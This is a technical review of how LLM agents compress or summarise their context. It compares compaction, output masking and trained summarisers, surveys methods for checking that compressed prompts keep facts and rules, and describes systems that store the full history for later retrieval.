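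A summary can also improve on the history. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the same 145 rounds picked out two search results that the agent had never followed up, an obituary of Achebe and the article itself. The summary marked the lead as unconfirmed, and the agent confirmed it in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

### Where the work is stored

The timing of the cut had opposite effects on research and coding. To measure how much the summary contributed, Chen and colleagues also ran the agent without one, giving it only its original instructions and, for coding, the files as they stood at the cut. The figures with a summary are averages over the twelve summarisers.

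| Cut after | Coding, files only | Coding, files and summary | Research, no summary | Research, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 66.7% | 64.0% | 26.9% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 72.7% | 15.4% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 86.1% | 7.4% | 34.6% |

A coding agent that lost its entire history at the last compaction still finished 71.9% of the tasks, because its earlier edits were in the files. When the researchers also reset the files, it finished 15.6%. After compaction, the agent succeeded in 86.9% of coding tasks where it had already made at least one edit, and in 53.0% where it had made none. The agent can check its edits by reading the code, but the summary is the only record of plans it has not yet carried out.

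An agent doing web research doesn't change the web, so everything it has learned is in its context. If its history is cut later, it has more findings to lose and fewer actions left to find them again. The summary raised success by about 26 points at every stage, but success still fell from 52.9% to 34.6% when the cut came later.

This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* had a fixed goal and kept their progress on disk. It also fits Belcak and colleagues' finding that frequent compaction did little harm to agents that could reopen their source files. The studies also differ in other ways. The coding histories in CompAct-Bench averaged under 6,000 tokens at the cut, so some summaries were limited to about 230 tokens. The OpenCode agents had no such limit on their summaries and had hours to recover.

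The age of the models also makes these results weaker evidence about current agents. Salle and colleagues tested models that their developers have since replaced. CompAct-Bench used newer summarisers, but neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. If better models write better summaries, as the spread of results in CompAct-Bench suggests, summarising may already harm task scores less than these studies found.

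### Hiding old tool outputs instead

If an agent can reread its files, it may not need a summary of them. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with automatic tests. Its method, observation masking, replaces each tool output older than ten turns with a short note that the output was omitted. The original request and the agent's own reasoning and commands stay. Tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so masking them removes most of the text without another model call.

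| Model | Full history | Outputs hidden | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |

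The table gives the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the cost per problem. Hiding outputs scored within a couple of points of summarisation in four of the five set-ups. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, which did best with its full history and lost 9 points with summaries and 4 with hidden outputs.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with hidden outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent give up. This may be a milder form of the error in CompAct-Bench, since an agent has less reason to stop when its history reads like steady progress.

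The two methods worked best together, with summarising as a last resort. On a 50-problem sample with Qwen3-Coder 480B, the researchers hid old outputs first and summarised only after 43 turns had built up. This cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone, and it solved slightly more problems. But when they applied the ten-turn rule to another agent program, OpenHands, performance fell sharply until they widened the range to 58 turns. This may be because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, and these use up the range.

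These results come from 2025 models and from software work, where tool outputs are long and mostly repeatable. The runs were also much shorter than those in the OpenCode study. Hiding outputs is safer for rules in the original request than a summary that replaces everything, because the request stays in the context. But hiding outputs only slows the growth of the history, so a long enough run will still need a summary.

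Yang and colleagues' method is an alternative to both, and makes a new selection from the stored history for each request. On 106 coding tasks with simulated user feedback, it roughly halved the history sent with each call, and quality was comparable.

### When the agent can look again but still does worse

Being able to fetch information again is different from already having it. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps through commands. The agent can query the apps again for anything it has looked up, so compaction should do little harm if access to the lost information were all that mattered.

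Summarising its history made the open model MiniMax-M3 perform considerably worse. It solved 85.7% of 168 tasks with its full history, but 71.4% when the researchers limited its context to 4,096 tokens and summarised the rest with the best existing prompt, which came from OpenClaw. It also became less consistent, solving 59.5% of the tasks in both of two runs with summaries, compared with 77.4% with the full history. On the hardest tasks, average success fell from 75.4% to 60.3%.

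Min and colleagues examined 590 compactions by restoring the app to its exact state and letting the agent continue from either the original messages or the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action produced an error about 11 percentage points more often, and from the second action on, the agent repeated earlier queries more often. In a separate test at the point where a run should have ended, with only 2,000 tokens of context, the agent often did not recognise that it had finished. It stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary and in 66.6% when it had the full history.

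They conclude that a summary can list the facts correctly and still leave the agent unsure where it is in the task. The last few messages show what the agent has just tried and what happened, but a summary turns them into a general account of progress. In line with this, dropping the oldest messages without summarising them did as well as summarising on a development set of 147 tasks, at limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. It did worse on the 168 test tasks, at 63.7%, so keeping recent messages is not always enough.

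Much of the damage came from the wording of the summarisation prompt. The researchers generated three summaries at each of 12 compaction points, found which one led to the fewest errors and repeated actions, and had a model rewrite the prompt to favour summaries like it. With the new prompt, MiniMax-M3 solved 77.1% of the tasks and Kimi K2.7 Code solved 84.5%. Kimi had solved 46.1% with OpenClaw's prompt and 82.7% with its full history. The researchers tuned and tested the prompt only on AppWorld, and 4,096 tokens is far below the limit of any commercial agent, so both the damage from summarising and the improvement from the new prompt may be smaller elsewhere.

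### Training an agent to work from summaries

A prompt can change what the summary contains but not how the agent uses it. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write better summaries and to use them better. (Yang and colleagues' method of the same name is unrelated.) The usual training approach rewards the model only if the whole task succeeds, which is weak evidence about any one summary because dozens of later actions also affect the outcome.

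RECAP adds a second signal, which measures how far a summary changes what the agent does next. The model continues from the summary, and the software then computes, for each token it writes, the probabilities it would have given with the original history in place. The difference at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*),

summed over all possible tokens, where *p* is a token's probability given the summary and *q* its probability given the full history. Suppose an agent has already found the answer to a question. With the full history it has a 90% chance of answering and a 10% chance of searching again. If the summary leaves out the finding, the chances might be 20% and 80%, and the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If the summary keeps the finding and the chances are 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.01.

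RECAP adds up the divergence over everything the model writes until the next compaction. It gives summaries with lower totals a higher reward, and it also uses the total to train the model to act from the summary alone as it would with the full history.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Context limit | Web research | Software problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no compaction | 128,000 | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Untrained, with compaction | 32,000 | 40.7% | 45.8% |
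| Trained on task success, no compaction | 128,000 | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Trained on task success, with compaction | 32,000 | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Trained with RECAP, with compaction | 32,000 | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Compaction lowered the untrained model's score by 8.5 points in web research and 4.0 in software, and research also lost more than software in CompAct-Bench. After training on task success, the gap between the versions with and without compaction was larger in software (8.7 points) than in research (5.6), so being able to reread files does not always limit the loss. RECAP closed most of the gap in research (a gain of 4.6 points) and half of it in software (4.3 points). The research gain is about the size of the variation between research test runs, while the software gain is much larger than the variation between software runs.

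Rewarding better summaries alone lowered the web research score by 1.5 points and raised the software score by 1.1. Teaching the model to act as it would have with the full history raised both scores slightly, by 2.1 and 0.3 points, and large gains came only when the researchers combined the two methods. The model trained with RECAP also made fewer tool calls than the one trained on task success alone (19.9 instead of 23.4 per research question), which suggests that it put less effort into finding things a second time. It is not yet known whether a similar shortfall in training explains why repeated compaction hurt GPT-5.3-Codex but not GPT-5.4, because nobody has published such an experiment on models of that size.

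## How can a compressed prompt be checked, and what should happen when the check fails?

RECAP scores a summary by how much it changes what the agent does next, which is practical in training, where the full history is available. A deployed application has to decide whether to trust a single shortened text, often before anyone has asked a question about it. Some checks compare the shortened text's wording with the original's, while others test for particular facts or rules. A few don't use the original and test only whether the remaining text can support an answer.

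### Similarity scores

BERTScore, the similarity measure from the Selective Context tests, relies on a small language model that converts every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the words around it. Software then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. The average over the compressed text's tokens is the precision *P*, the average over the original's tokens is the recall *R*, and the score is

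2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is 1 for identical texts.

Suppose a compressor deletes only the word "not" from the invented shop's 26-word policy, so that the clause about refunding sale items becomes "but do refund them". Suppose also that the other 25 words match their counterparts at 0.97, because their context has changed slightly, and that the closest match for "not" scores 0.60 (both figures are invented). Precision is 0.97, recall is (25 × 0.97 + 0.60)/26, or 0.956, and the score is 0.96. Deleting a "the" would lower the score by about as much. One missing word lowers the score less in a longer text.

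Tests on real sentences gave similar results. According to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), earlier studies found that scores from BERTScore and similar measures dropped when sentences were changed in other ways but stayed fairly high when they were negated. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as a pair likely to score high.

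In *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Chokshi (2026) used BERTScore to evaluate a compressor that applies fixed rules, such as deleting common words. GPT-4o-mini answered the full and compressed versions of 1,242 prompts, and BERTScore measured how similar each pair of answers was. With every rule applied, the compressor kept about 60% of the tokens and the answers scored 0.876. A control that left the prompts almost unchanged scored 0.978, so lost information does not explain all of the shortfall from 1.

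At a milder setting, the averages for eleven kinds of task ranged only from 0.880 to 0.929. The lowest was for commonsense questions, which asked GPT-4o-mini to choose the most plausible ending for a short scene. After compression, it often chose a different ending. A second measure, which turns each whole answer into a single vector, showed this change much more clearly, with a score of 0.674 for the commonsense questions and 0.83 to 0.92 for the other tasks.

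Chokshi's rules never delete "not", "no" or "never", which is safer than relying on a similarity score to detect their loss. Other words, such as "unless", can also limit an instruction. The most aggressive setting keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives, numbers, question words and negations, so it would shorten "Do not refund unless the manager approves" to something like "Do not refund manager approves".

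Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FleetOpt*, shorten prompts to make better use of servers. In one of their set-ups, a prompt slightly too long for the short-prompt servers would otherwise go to machines that handle an eighth as many requests at once. On 300 such prompts, their software removed 15.4% of the tokens on average, with a BERTScore of 0.884. Chokshi's similar result compared answers, whereas FleetOpt's score appears to compare the prompts themselves. *FleetOpt* also reports that 85.6% of the original word sequence survived, which follows roughly from deleting 15.4% of the tokens. Neither figure shows whether a model could still do the task, which the study did not measure. As a precaution, the software leaves code uncompressed, but it does shorten search results, where losing one sentence can make another useless.

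### Asking questions of the short version

Researchers in automatic summarisation began using questions to check summaries because similarity scores missed factual errors. QAGS and FEQA, both from 2020, generate questions from a summary, answer them from the source document, and compare the answers with what the summary says. This exposes invented facts but not omissions, because the questions cover only what the summary includes. QuestEval, from 2021, also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them, which is the check needed to find what a compressed prompt has dropped.

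In the *Telegraph English* evaluation, GPT-4.1 read a passage of up to 1,000 words, wrote a question with its answer, reworded the answer so that string matching would not reveal it, and added three wrong options. A model then answered the question from the original text and again from the compressed text.

The measured loss depended on the questions. When they covered main points, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.7%. On 801 questions about details such as exact figures and conditions, with wrong options like 4.3% in place of 4.8%, it fell from 93.8% to 84.3%. These figures understate the loss, because a model can still pick the right one of four options when the fact is missing. If it guesses at random in those cases, the 9.5-point drop means about 12.7% of the details were lost.

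The main-point test also asked only one question per passage. If a passage holds 20 facts and compression removes one, a question about a randomly chosen fact detects the loss 5% of the time. The compressor did not reliably catch its own errors either. Its prompt includes a 12-point checklist that covers numbers and missing information, but the compressor still dropped the word "calendar" from a legal deadline.

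### Looking for each fact

*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks a complete list of the facts that one question depends on, rather than a sample of questions. GPT-5.2 judges whether the compressed text states or clearly implies each fact, and a case passes only if none is missing.

One of the 4,102 cases asks how many seats a party holds in the body to which the Prime Minister of Virelia is responsible. The country is fictional, so no model can answer from memory. The source describes both a Republic of Virelia, where the party has 175 seats, and a Federal State of Virelia, where it has 210. A compressed text that covers only the republic gives a reader the answer 175, with no sign that the question was ambiguous.

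Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google and the best of 17 compressors, kept every needed fact in 66.8% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 61.6%, and the purpose-built compressors in less than 10%. The two leading models had the question, worked examples and a prompt describing what to preserve, but they cut the sources to only about 3% to 8% of their original length, so lighter compression should lose fewer facts.

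To test whether failed checks matter, Man and colleagues gave 200 of the ambiguous questions to GPT-5.2 and counted a reply as correct only if it contained both answers. GPT-5.2 was correct 94.0% of the time with the original text, 96.0% with a compressed text that had passed the check, and 11.5% with one that had failed. They used only questions for which at least one compressor had succeeded, so the 96.0% shows that compressed texts can be good enough but doesn't measure how often they are.

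The check can also be wrong. GPT-5.2 agreed with human judges on 93% of 300 verdicts about single facts. If errors are independent, about a quarter of cases with four facts will have at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.93⁴ = 0.25). Failures are also harder to find with better compressors, because these more often miss only one fact. Among 991 cases that four sizes of Gemma 4 all failed, the smallest model missed exactly one fact in 15.8% and the largest in 61.0%.

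Man and colleagues could build their lists because they knew the question and reviewed every case by hand, but in a live application, software has to build the list.

### Checking commitments

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose a way to do this for prompts and chat histories. A commitment is anything whose loss could make a later response wrong, such as a rule, a decision, a preference or a safety limit. They store each one as an "atom", a record with nine fields: type, subject, predicate, value, strength (must, should or may), scope, location in the source, the extractor's confidence, and the risk if it is lost.

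They also sort the ways in which compression can damage a commitment into eight types. The examples below apply them to the invented shop.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The rule on sale items is missing |
| Weakening | "Refunds on sale items may be limited" |
| Mutation | "Within 30 days" becomes "within a few weeks" |
| Polarity flip | "We refund sale items" |
| Scope error | "We exchange but do not refund any item" |
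| Temporal or decision error | A policy that the shop withdrew last year reappears as current |
| Hallucinated commitment | "Customers must show a receipt", which the shop never required |
| Safety-boundary erasure | "Never read out a customer's card number" is missing |

The procedure has eight steps. Here it is for the part of the shop's policy that forbids refunds on sale items:

1. **Segment.** The software sorts the text into regions such as goals, decisions and constraints. The policy goes under constraints.
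2. **Extract.** A model or a set of rules writes the atom. Its subject is "sale items", its predicate "refund allowed", its value "no" and its strength "must". The atom also points to the original sentence.
3. **Normalise.** "Do not refund", "no refunds" and "refund=false" all become the same record.
4. **Find conflicts.** Two atoms conflict if their type, subject, predicate and scope match but their values are incompatible.
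5. **Rank.** The software adds up scores for relevance to the current request, recency, risk and similar qualities.
6. **Encode.** It writes the top atoms in a compact notation until the budget runs out, for example "sale_items: refund=no". For high-risk atoms it keeps the original words.
7. **Verify.** It decodes the short version back into atoms and compares them with the high-priority ones from step 2. If the encoding lost the "no", the decoded atom has the same subject and predicate but the opposite value, so the software reports a conflict. If the atom is missing, it reports an omission.
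8. **Fall back.** If verification fails or confidence is low, it adds the original sentence, raises the budget, switches to a standard format (JSON), or leaves the text uncompressed.

Confidence is a weighted sum of five tests: whether the exact source words support the atom (0.30), whether independent extractors agree (0.25), whether decoding recovers the atom (0.20), whether the record is valid (0.15), and whether the source has an obvious marker such as a number or a "not" (0.10). If the refund rule fails only the agreement test, it scores 0.75. If decoding also fails, it scores 0.55, which is under the 0.70 limit, so the software adds the source sentence. If the record is also invalid, it scores 0.40. Below 0.50, the software keeps the whole original message for any commitment that would be harmful to lose, and Trukhina and Vashkelis put negations in that group. The software keeps the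 source text of safety rules whatever the score. The weights and limits are untuned starting values.

Verification compares the short version only with the atoms that the extractor found, so step 7 does not detect a rule that step 2 missed. The separate rule extractor that Wang and colleagues tested has the same limitation. Atoms also do not show how rules relate. The shop's general promise of refunds within 30 days has "any item" as its subject, so by the definition in step 4 it does not conflict with the rule on sale items. Both records appear with no link between them, and the reader model has to work out that the sale-item rule limits the general promise.

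There is little evidence that the method works. Trukhina and Vashkelis took five short prompts and chat histories, marked 12 to 15 commitments in each, and wrote five shortened versions.

| Version | Retained fraction | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose summary | 0.32 | 61% |
| Structured prose | 0.76 | 100% |
| JSON | 1.29 | 100% |
| Their compact notation | 0.78 | 100% |
| Their shortest notation | 0.58 | 94% |

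They chose the commitments, wrote every version and did the scoring, so the perfect scores show only that they could find what they had put in their own text. They acknowledge that this is circular and propose a fairer test, in which a model that has never seen the original reconstructs the commitments from the short version. The lengths are uncertain too, because they counted words and punctuation marks instead of tokens. With an OpenAI tokenizer, one example in their notation grew from 67 to 93 tokens, while an example in a JSON format shrank from 115 to 74. Careful, structured prose did as well as the notation, which suggests that listing the commitments matters more than the format.

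### Judging whether the remaining text is enough

Joren and colleagues designed their test of sufficient context to work without the right answer or the original text. The test checks only whether some plausible answer to the question follows from the context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

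Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels 93% of the time with a worked example in its prompt and 87.0% of the time without one. FLAMe, a smaller model trained for grading, reached 87.8% agreement. Searching the text for the known answer reached 80.9%, but this requires having the answer in advance.

The models often answered correctly even when the judge found the context insufficient, so refusing in every such case would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the judge's verdict and the language model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system refuse when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers was 2 to 10 points higher than with confidence alone. On MuSiQue, the verdict added nothing for Gemma 27B, which was wrong so often that its confidence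 already identified most of the errors.

The definition has a serious gap for compressed text, because it can be used to detect a missing answer but not a missing exception. Without its sentence on sale items, the shop's policy still supports a plausible answer to the customer's question, so it counts as sufficient. A text that contains a wrong answer can pass the test because the test was designed to work without knowing the right one. The same problem occurs with Virelia, where a text about the republic alone supports a definite answer.

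Like SELD, the test needs a question. An agent's summary can be checked without one by comparing the agent's next few actions with and without compaction, as Min and colleagues did. This requires a copy of the apps that software can reset, so it is better suited to tuning a summarisation prompt than to protecting a live inbox. It also won't detect the loss of a rule that doesn't come up within those few actions.

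### Training the reader model to refuse

In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) built the check into the reader model. One of their questions is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and the answer is Mike Medavoy. When compression removed his name but left the surrounding text, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Kevin Smith".

The researchers trained the model to answer or refuse depending on how much of the needed text survived compression. They used KVzip, a method for deleting KV-cache entries, to choose which tokens of a MuSiQue context to keep, and gave the model only those tokens, as ordinary text. The training target was the correct answer if at least 80% of each short answer phrase had survived, and a fixed refusal if less than 30% of any phrase had. They discarded the cases in between. About 2,600 examples were enough to train an adapter,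 a small set of added weights, with 10.1 million parameters, or 0.13% of the model's size.

In 463 test cases, 366 of which called for a refusal, confident wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 232 to 7, a drop of 97%. The overall share of right decisions rose from 32% to 86%, but this increase is not very informative. A rule that refused whenever the retained fraction was below 0.80, without reading the text, would have scored 93%, because almost every question was unanswerable at low retained fractions.

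A better comparison is with the untrained model instructed to refuse when the evidence is insufficient. At a retained fraction of 0.80, where nearly all the questions were answerable, the instructed model refused 49% of the answerable ones. The adapter refused 3%, and a version trained on the deletions of three compressors refused 10%. At 0.50, where answerable and unanswerable questions were about equally common, the trained model outperformed the instructed one by 7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.17). Training on random token deletions worked as well as training on KVzip's deletions, so a developer may not need the compressor's own output to build a training set.

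The method did much worse with real compressed caches, where the model first reads everything and the software then deletes entries. The untrained model correctly answered only 4 of 97 questions whose evidence had survived. After training on such caches, it answered 24 correctly. At a retained fraction of 0.80, it made the right decision in 31.5% of cases.

The adapter also has trouble with nearly complete texts that have lost one fact, the case that matters most for light compression. At 0.80, three separately trained adapters all answered the same four of seven such questions wrongly. The labels are imperfect too, since an LLM judge agreed with 80% of a sample of 400. Most disagreements were cases of referential dangling, where compression kept the answer but removed the link to it. Customers of commercial models usually can't attach their own adapter. Nobody has tested the method on missing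 exceptions, where the remaining text gives a complete but wrong answer.

### Refuse, ask, keep more or send the original

The checks differ in what they have to read each time, which largely determines their cost.

| Check | Reads the original | Needs the question | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two texts | yes | no | A small model processes both |
| Similarity of the two answers | yes | yes | The reader model runs on both texts |
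| Questions written from the source | yes | no | An LLM writes the questions; the reader answers them |
| List of facts | yes, to write the list | yes | A strong model judges each fact |
| Commitments | yes | optional | Extraction and decoding |
| Sufficient context | no | yes | One call on the short text |
| Trained refusal | no | yes | None after training |

Checks that read only the short text cannot notice an exception that left no trace there. To find one, a check has to read the original, as SELD also does, and this can cancel the saving. Let the full prompt cost 1, the compressed one *r* and the check *c*, and suppose that a share *p* of prompts fails and goes to the model in full. Leaving out the cost of compression and of the model's reply, the average cost is

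*c* + (1 − *p*)*r* + *p*.

With *r* = 0.30 and *p* = 0.20, having the reader model check only the short text adds 0.30, for a total cost of 0.74. If the same model also reads the original, the check costs 1.30 and the total is 1.74, far more than sending the original from the start. Using a checking model at a tenth of the price to read both texts lowers the total to 0.57.

The safest response to a failed check is to send the original, if it fits in the context window. Adding back only some of the text uses fewer tokens. *ECoRAG* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ranks the sentences of the search results and starts with the best one. A model with 0.77 billion parameters judges whether the text is enough, and the software adds the next sentence until the model judges the text sufficient or the text reaches a token limit. On Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, GPT-4o-mini matched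 the reference answer exactly for 36.5% of questions when given an average of 632 tokens, 36.1% when given all 13,905 tokens and 31.9% when given no text. On TriviaQA it reached 65.3%, hardly more than the 64.8% it reached with no text, so that result is a weak test of the selected text. The loop also stops as soon as the text seems sufficient, so if the shop's 30-day rule ranked first, the software might never add the exception.

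Rerunning a compressor with a larger budget helps mainly if the compressor is good. When Man and colleagues raised the output limit from half to twice the default, the share of cases in which all the needed facts were kept rose by 32.8 percentage points for the three strongest general models, but by only 3.9 for the three weakest. BRIEF-Pro, a purpose-built compressor, gained 55.7 points on questions with a single chain of facts, but at most 1.2 where the source supported several answers, because more space did not help it detect the additional answers.

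Refusing prevents a wrong answer but leaves the task undone. At a retained fraction of 0.05, refusal was the correct response in all 100 of Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's test cases, so a model that always responded correctly would have completed none of the tasks. Refusal makes most sense when a mistake would be expensive and a person can take over, as with a refund.

Joren and colleagues mention asking for more information as an alternative, but none of these studies tested it. Whether it works depends on who has the missing information. An agent that is unsure whether it may delete emails can ask the user, who knows the answer. A customer asking about her jacket can't supply the shop's policy, so the assistant has to get it from the original text.

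Software that summarizes an agent's history has to check the summary before the summary replaces the full text. If the check fails and the history is already too long for the context window, the software can't send the original, so it has to either write a longer summary or copy the doubtful passages into the context word for word.

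## Does keeping the original within reach solve the problem?

A failed check does less harm if the full text still exists somewhere. Lossless encoding and recoverable compression both prevent permanent loss, but lossless encoding saves only a modest share of the tokens, and models often don't fetch stored text even when they can.

### Encoding a prompt without losing any of it

Long prompts contain repeated sequences, and code has more of them than prose because of its indentation, import lines and recurring function names. In *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens*, Harvill, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced each repeated sequence with a single new token, a meta-token. A dictionary at the start of the prompt gives the sequence each meta-token stands for, so software can restore the original exactly.

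A sequence of N tokens that appears K times takes up N × K tokens. With a meta-token, the dictionary entry takes 1 + N tokens and the text itself takes K, so the replacement shortens the prompt whenever

N × K > 1 + N + K.

For compression to save tokens, a two-token sequence has to appear at least four times, a three-token sequence at least three times, and a longer one at least twice. A 12-token company name that appears 400 times in a contract would shrink from 4,800 tokens to 413.

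The model has to learn this scheme because meta-tokens are new to its vocabulary and their meanings change with every prompt. Harvill and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on two tasks in which every character can matter: answering questions about a tree diagram written as indented text, and predicting the next line of code in a software project. The prompts shrank by 27% and 18%, respectively.

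| Task and model | Full prompt | Meta-tokens | LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a node's children, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 99.8% | 98.3% | 36.6% |
| Next line of code, StarCoder2 3B | 32.2% | 24.5% | 0.4% |
| Next line of code, StarCoder2 15B | 36.9% | 32.9% | 0.3% |

LLMLingua-2 kept the same share of the tree prompts as the meta-tokens did, and more of the code (91%). The comparison disadvantages LLMLingua-2 because it was trained on meeting transcripts and the models were not trained on its output. But any method that deletes text is poorly suited to these tasks, because one missing space in an indented tree can attach a node to the wrong parent.

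The models still did worse with meta-tokens than with the full prompt, although both contain the same information. The gap on code was 7.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.0 points for the 15-billion one. Harvill and colleagues expect larger models with more training to close it, but they tested nothing larger. Customers of commercial models can't add tokens to the vocabulary, but they can define abbreviations in ordinary text, which saves less when an abbreviation takes several tokens.

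Some lossless compression saves no tokens. *LoPace* (Ulla, 2026) converts a prompt to token numbers, packs each number into two or four bytes, and compresses the result with Zstandard, a general-purpose compression program. On 386 prompts, this saved an average of 72.2% of the storage space. A language model cannot read the packed file, so software has to restore the full text first, and the model reads as many tokens as before. LoPace is therefore useful for saving space when storing the originals that recoverable compression needs to keep.

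### How software keeps the full record

The idea comes from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. *MemGPT* (2023) applied it to language models. The model reads only its main context, and everything else is stored in an external context. The model calls functions to search the external context and copy what it needs into the main one. Later systems differ mainly in who decides what to remove and what pointer they leave in its place.

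Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, built a system called Lossless Context Management into a coding agent named Volt. It works in four steps:

1. The software saves every message and tool result word for word in a database and never changes it.
2. When the context passes a first threshold, a model summarises the oldest messages in the background, and the software swaps in the summary between turns. Later summaries can cover earlier ones.
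3. The software attaches the identifiers of the original messages to each summary, so this link does not depend on the model.
4. The agent can search the whole record with one tool. A second tool expands a summary into its original messages, but only a sub-agent can use it. A sub-agent is a separate run of the model with its own context, which reports its findings to the main agent.

If a summary comes out longer than the text it replaces, the software requests bullet points at half the target length. If that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens.

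Ehrlich and Blackman use "lossless" to mean that the original stays in the database, where these tools can retrieve it. They write that the agent can return to any earlier state, but "we cannot deterministically guarantee that the agent will always do so". Files over 25,000 tokens are an exception, because the database holds only their location on disk and a description. If the agent later edits such a file, the version it read earlier is gone unless another program kept a copy.

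Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, let the agent choose what to move out of its context. Their system, VISTA, divides the context into numbered blocks and shows the agent each block's size, age and status on a dashboard. When the agent archives a block, the software writes the exact text to a file and leaves a handle in the context. The handle contains a short summary, the file's path and size, and a checksum, a short code computed from the text and used to detect later changes. The agent gets the text back by reading the file. The archive holds only text that entered the context, so if a search tool returned only the first page of results, the later pages are not in the archive.

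*Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes Scroll, which records every event in a numbered log. The model writes Python code to search the log, retrieve events by number and compute with them, and it sees only what the code prints. At each step the model also writes a headline recording the task, what it has verified and what comes next. When old text is removed from the context, its headlines remain with the matching event numbers.

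Recursive language models take this approach furthest, because the prompt never enters the context whole. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only the prompt's length, its first few words and how to access the rest. The model writes code to look at parts of the prompt, and that code can call a language model on any slice, thousands of times if necessary. The model sees only a short part of any long output from its code, so it has to keep intermediate results in variables.

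### Following one lost detail

Suppose the invented shop's assistant read the returns policy early in a long conversation with a business customer. The software has since summarised that part as "refunds within 30 days", and the sentence on sale items is now only in the database. The customer asks for a refund on a jacket from the sale. To answer correctly, the model has to recognise that the summary may be missing something, find the right record, read it, and have room for it in its context. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently, the model would recover the sentence 66% of the time.

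A model has to suspect a gap before it will consult the original, but the summary reads like a complete rule, so nothing prompts the model to check it. *RAMPART* (2026) describes a system that assembles an agent's context from blocks. After the software removed the block describing a tool, the model neither called the tool nor mentioned it, and the paper reports that the agent did not know it had forgotten.

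The model's confidence is not a reliable sign of missing information either. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations*, Liu (2026) planted a fact in each of four conversations and then replaced it with a short summary. In two of the four, GPT-4o-mini became more confident in its own wording. It recommended restaurants cautiously when its input mentioned a peanut allergy, but fluently when it did not. Four conversations are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show that confidence does not always drop when information is missing.

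One remedy is to leave a marker where text was removed. Liu replaces each removed stretch of conversation with a bookmark of about eight tokens, such as "allergy, peanut, budget", and gives the model a tool to fetch the full text. *Wait...what was I doing?* describes Claude Code's notice after compaction, which warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. A bookmark for the shop's policy would probably contain "refund", which might prompt the model to fetch the full text, but only if the model doubted the rule it already had.

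In Liu's larger tests, the model called the tool 96% of the time but picked the right page only 57% of the time when the bookmarks were too similar. In a small test with three to five bookmarks per conversation, it picked the right page 95.2% of the time.

Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that keyword search has a different weakness, because the agent must already know which words to look for. A search for "jacket" will miss a rule about "sale items", while a search for "refund" will return the rule along with every other message in which a customer asked for one. Lin and colleagues found that Scroll's remaining errors on questions spanning many conversations came from code whose filters were too narrow and missed part of the evidence.

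The software can search the stored history instead of leaving that to the model. Yang and colleagues' method selects from the history again for each request, so it does not depend on the model noticing that something is missing. In one coding session, the agent had searched for a set of functions at the start, and the result stayed out of its context for the next seven user turns. Then the user asked the agent to verify those functions and named six of them. The old result matched the request better than any of the other 97 blocks of history, so the software put it back. This works well when the user names what is needed, which a message such as "keep going" does not do.

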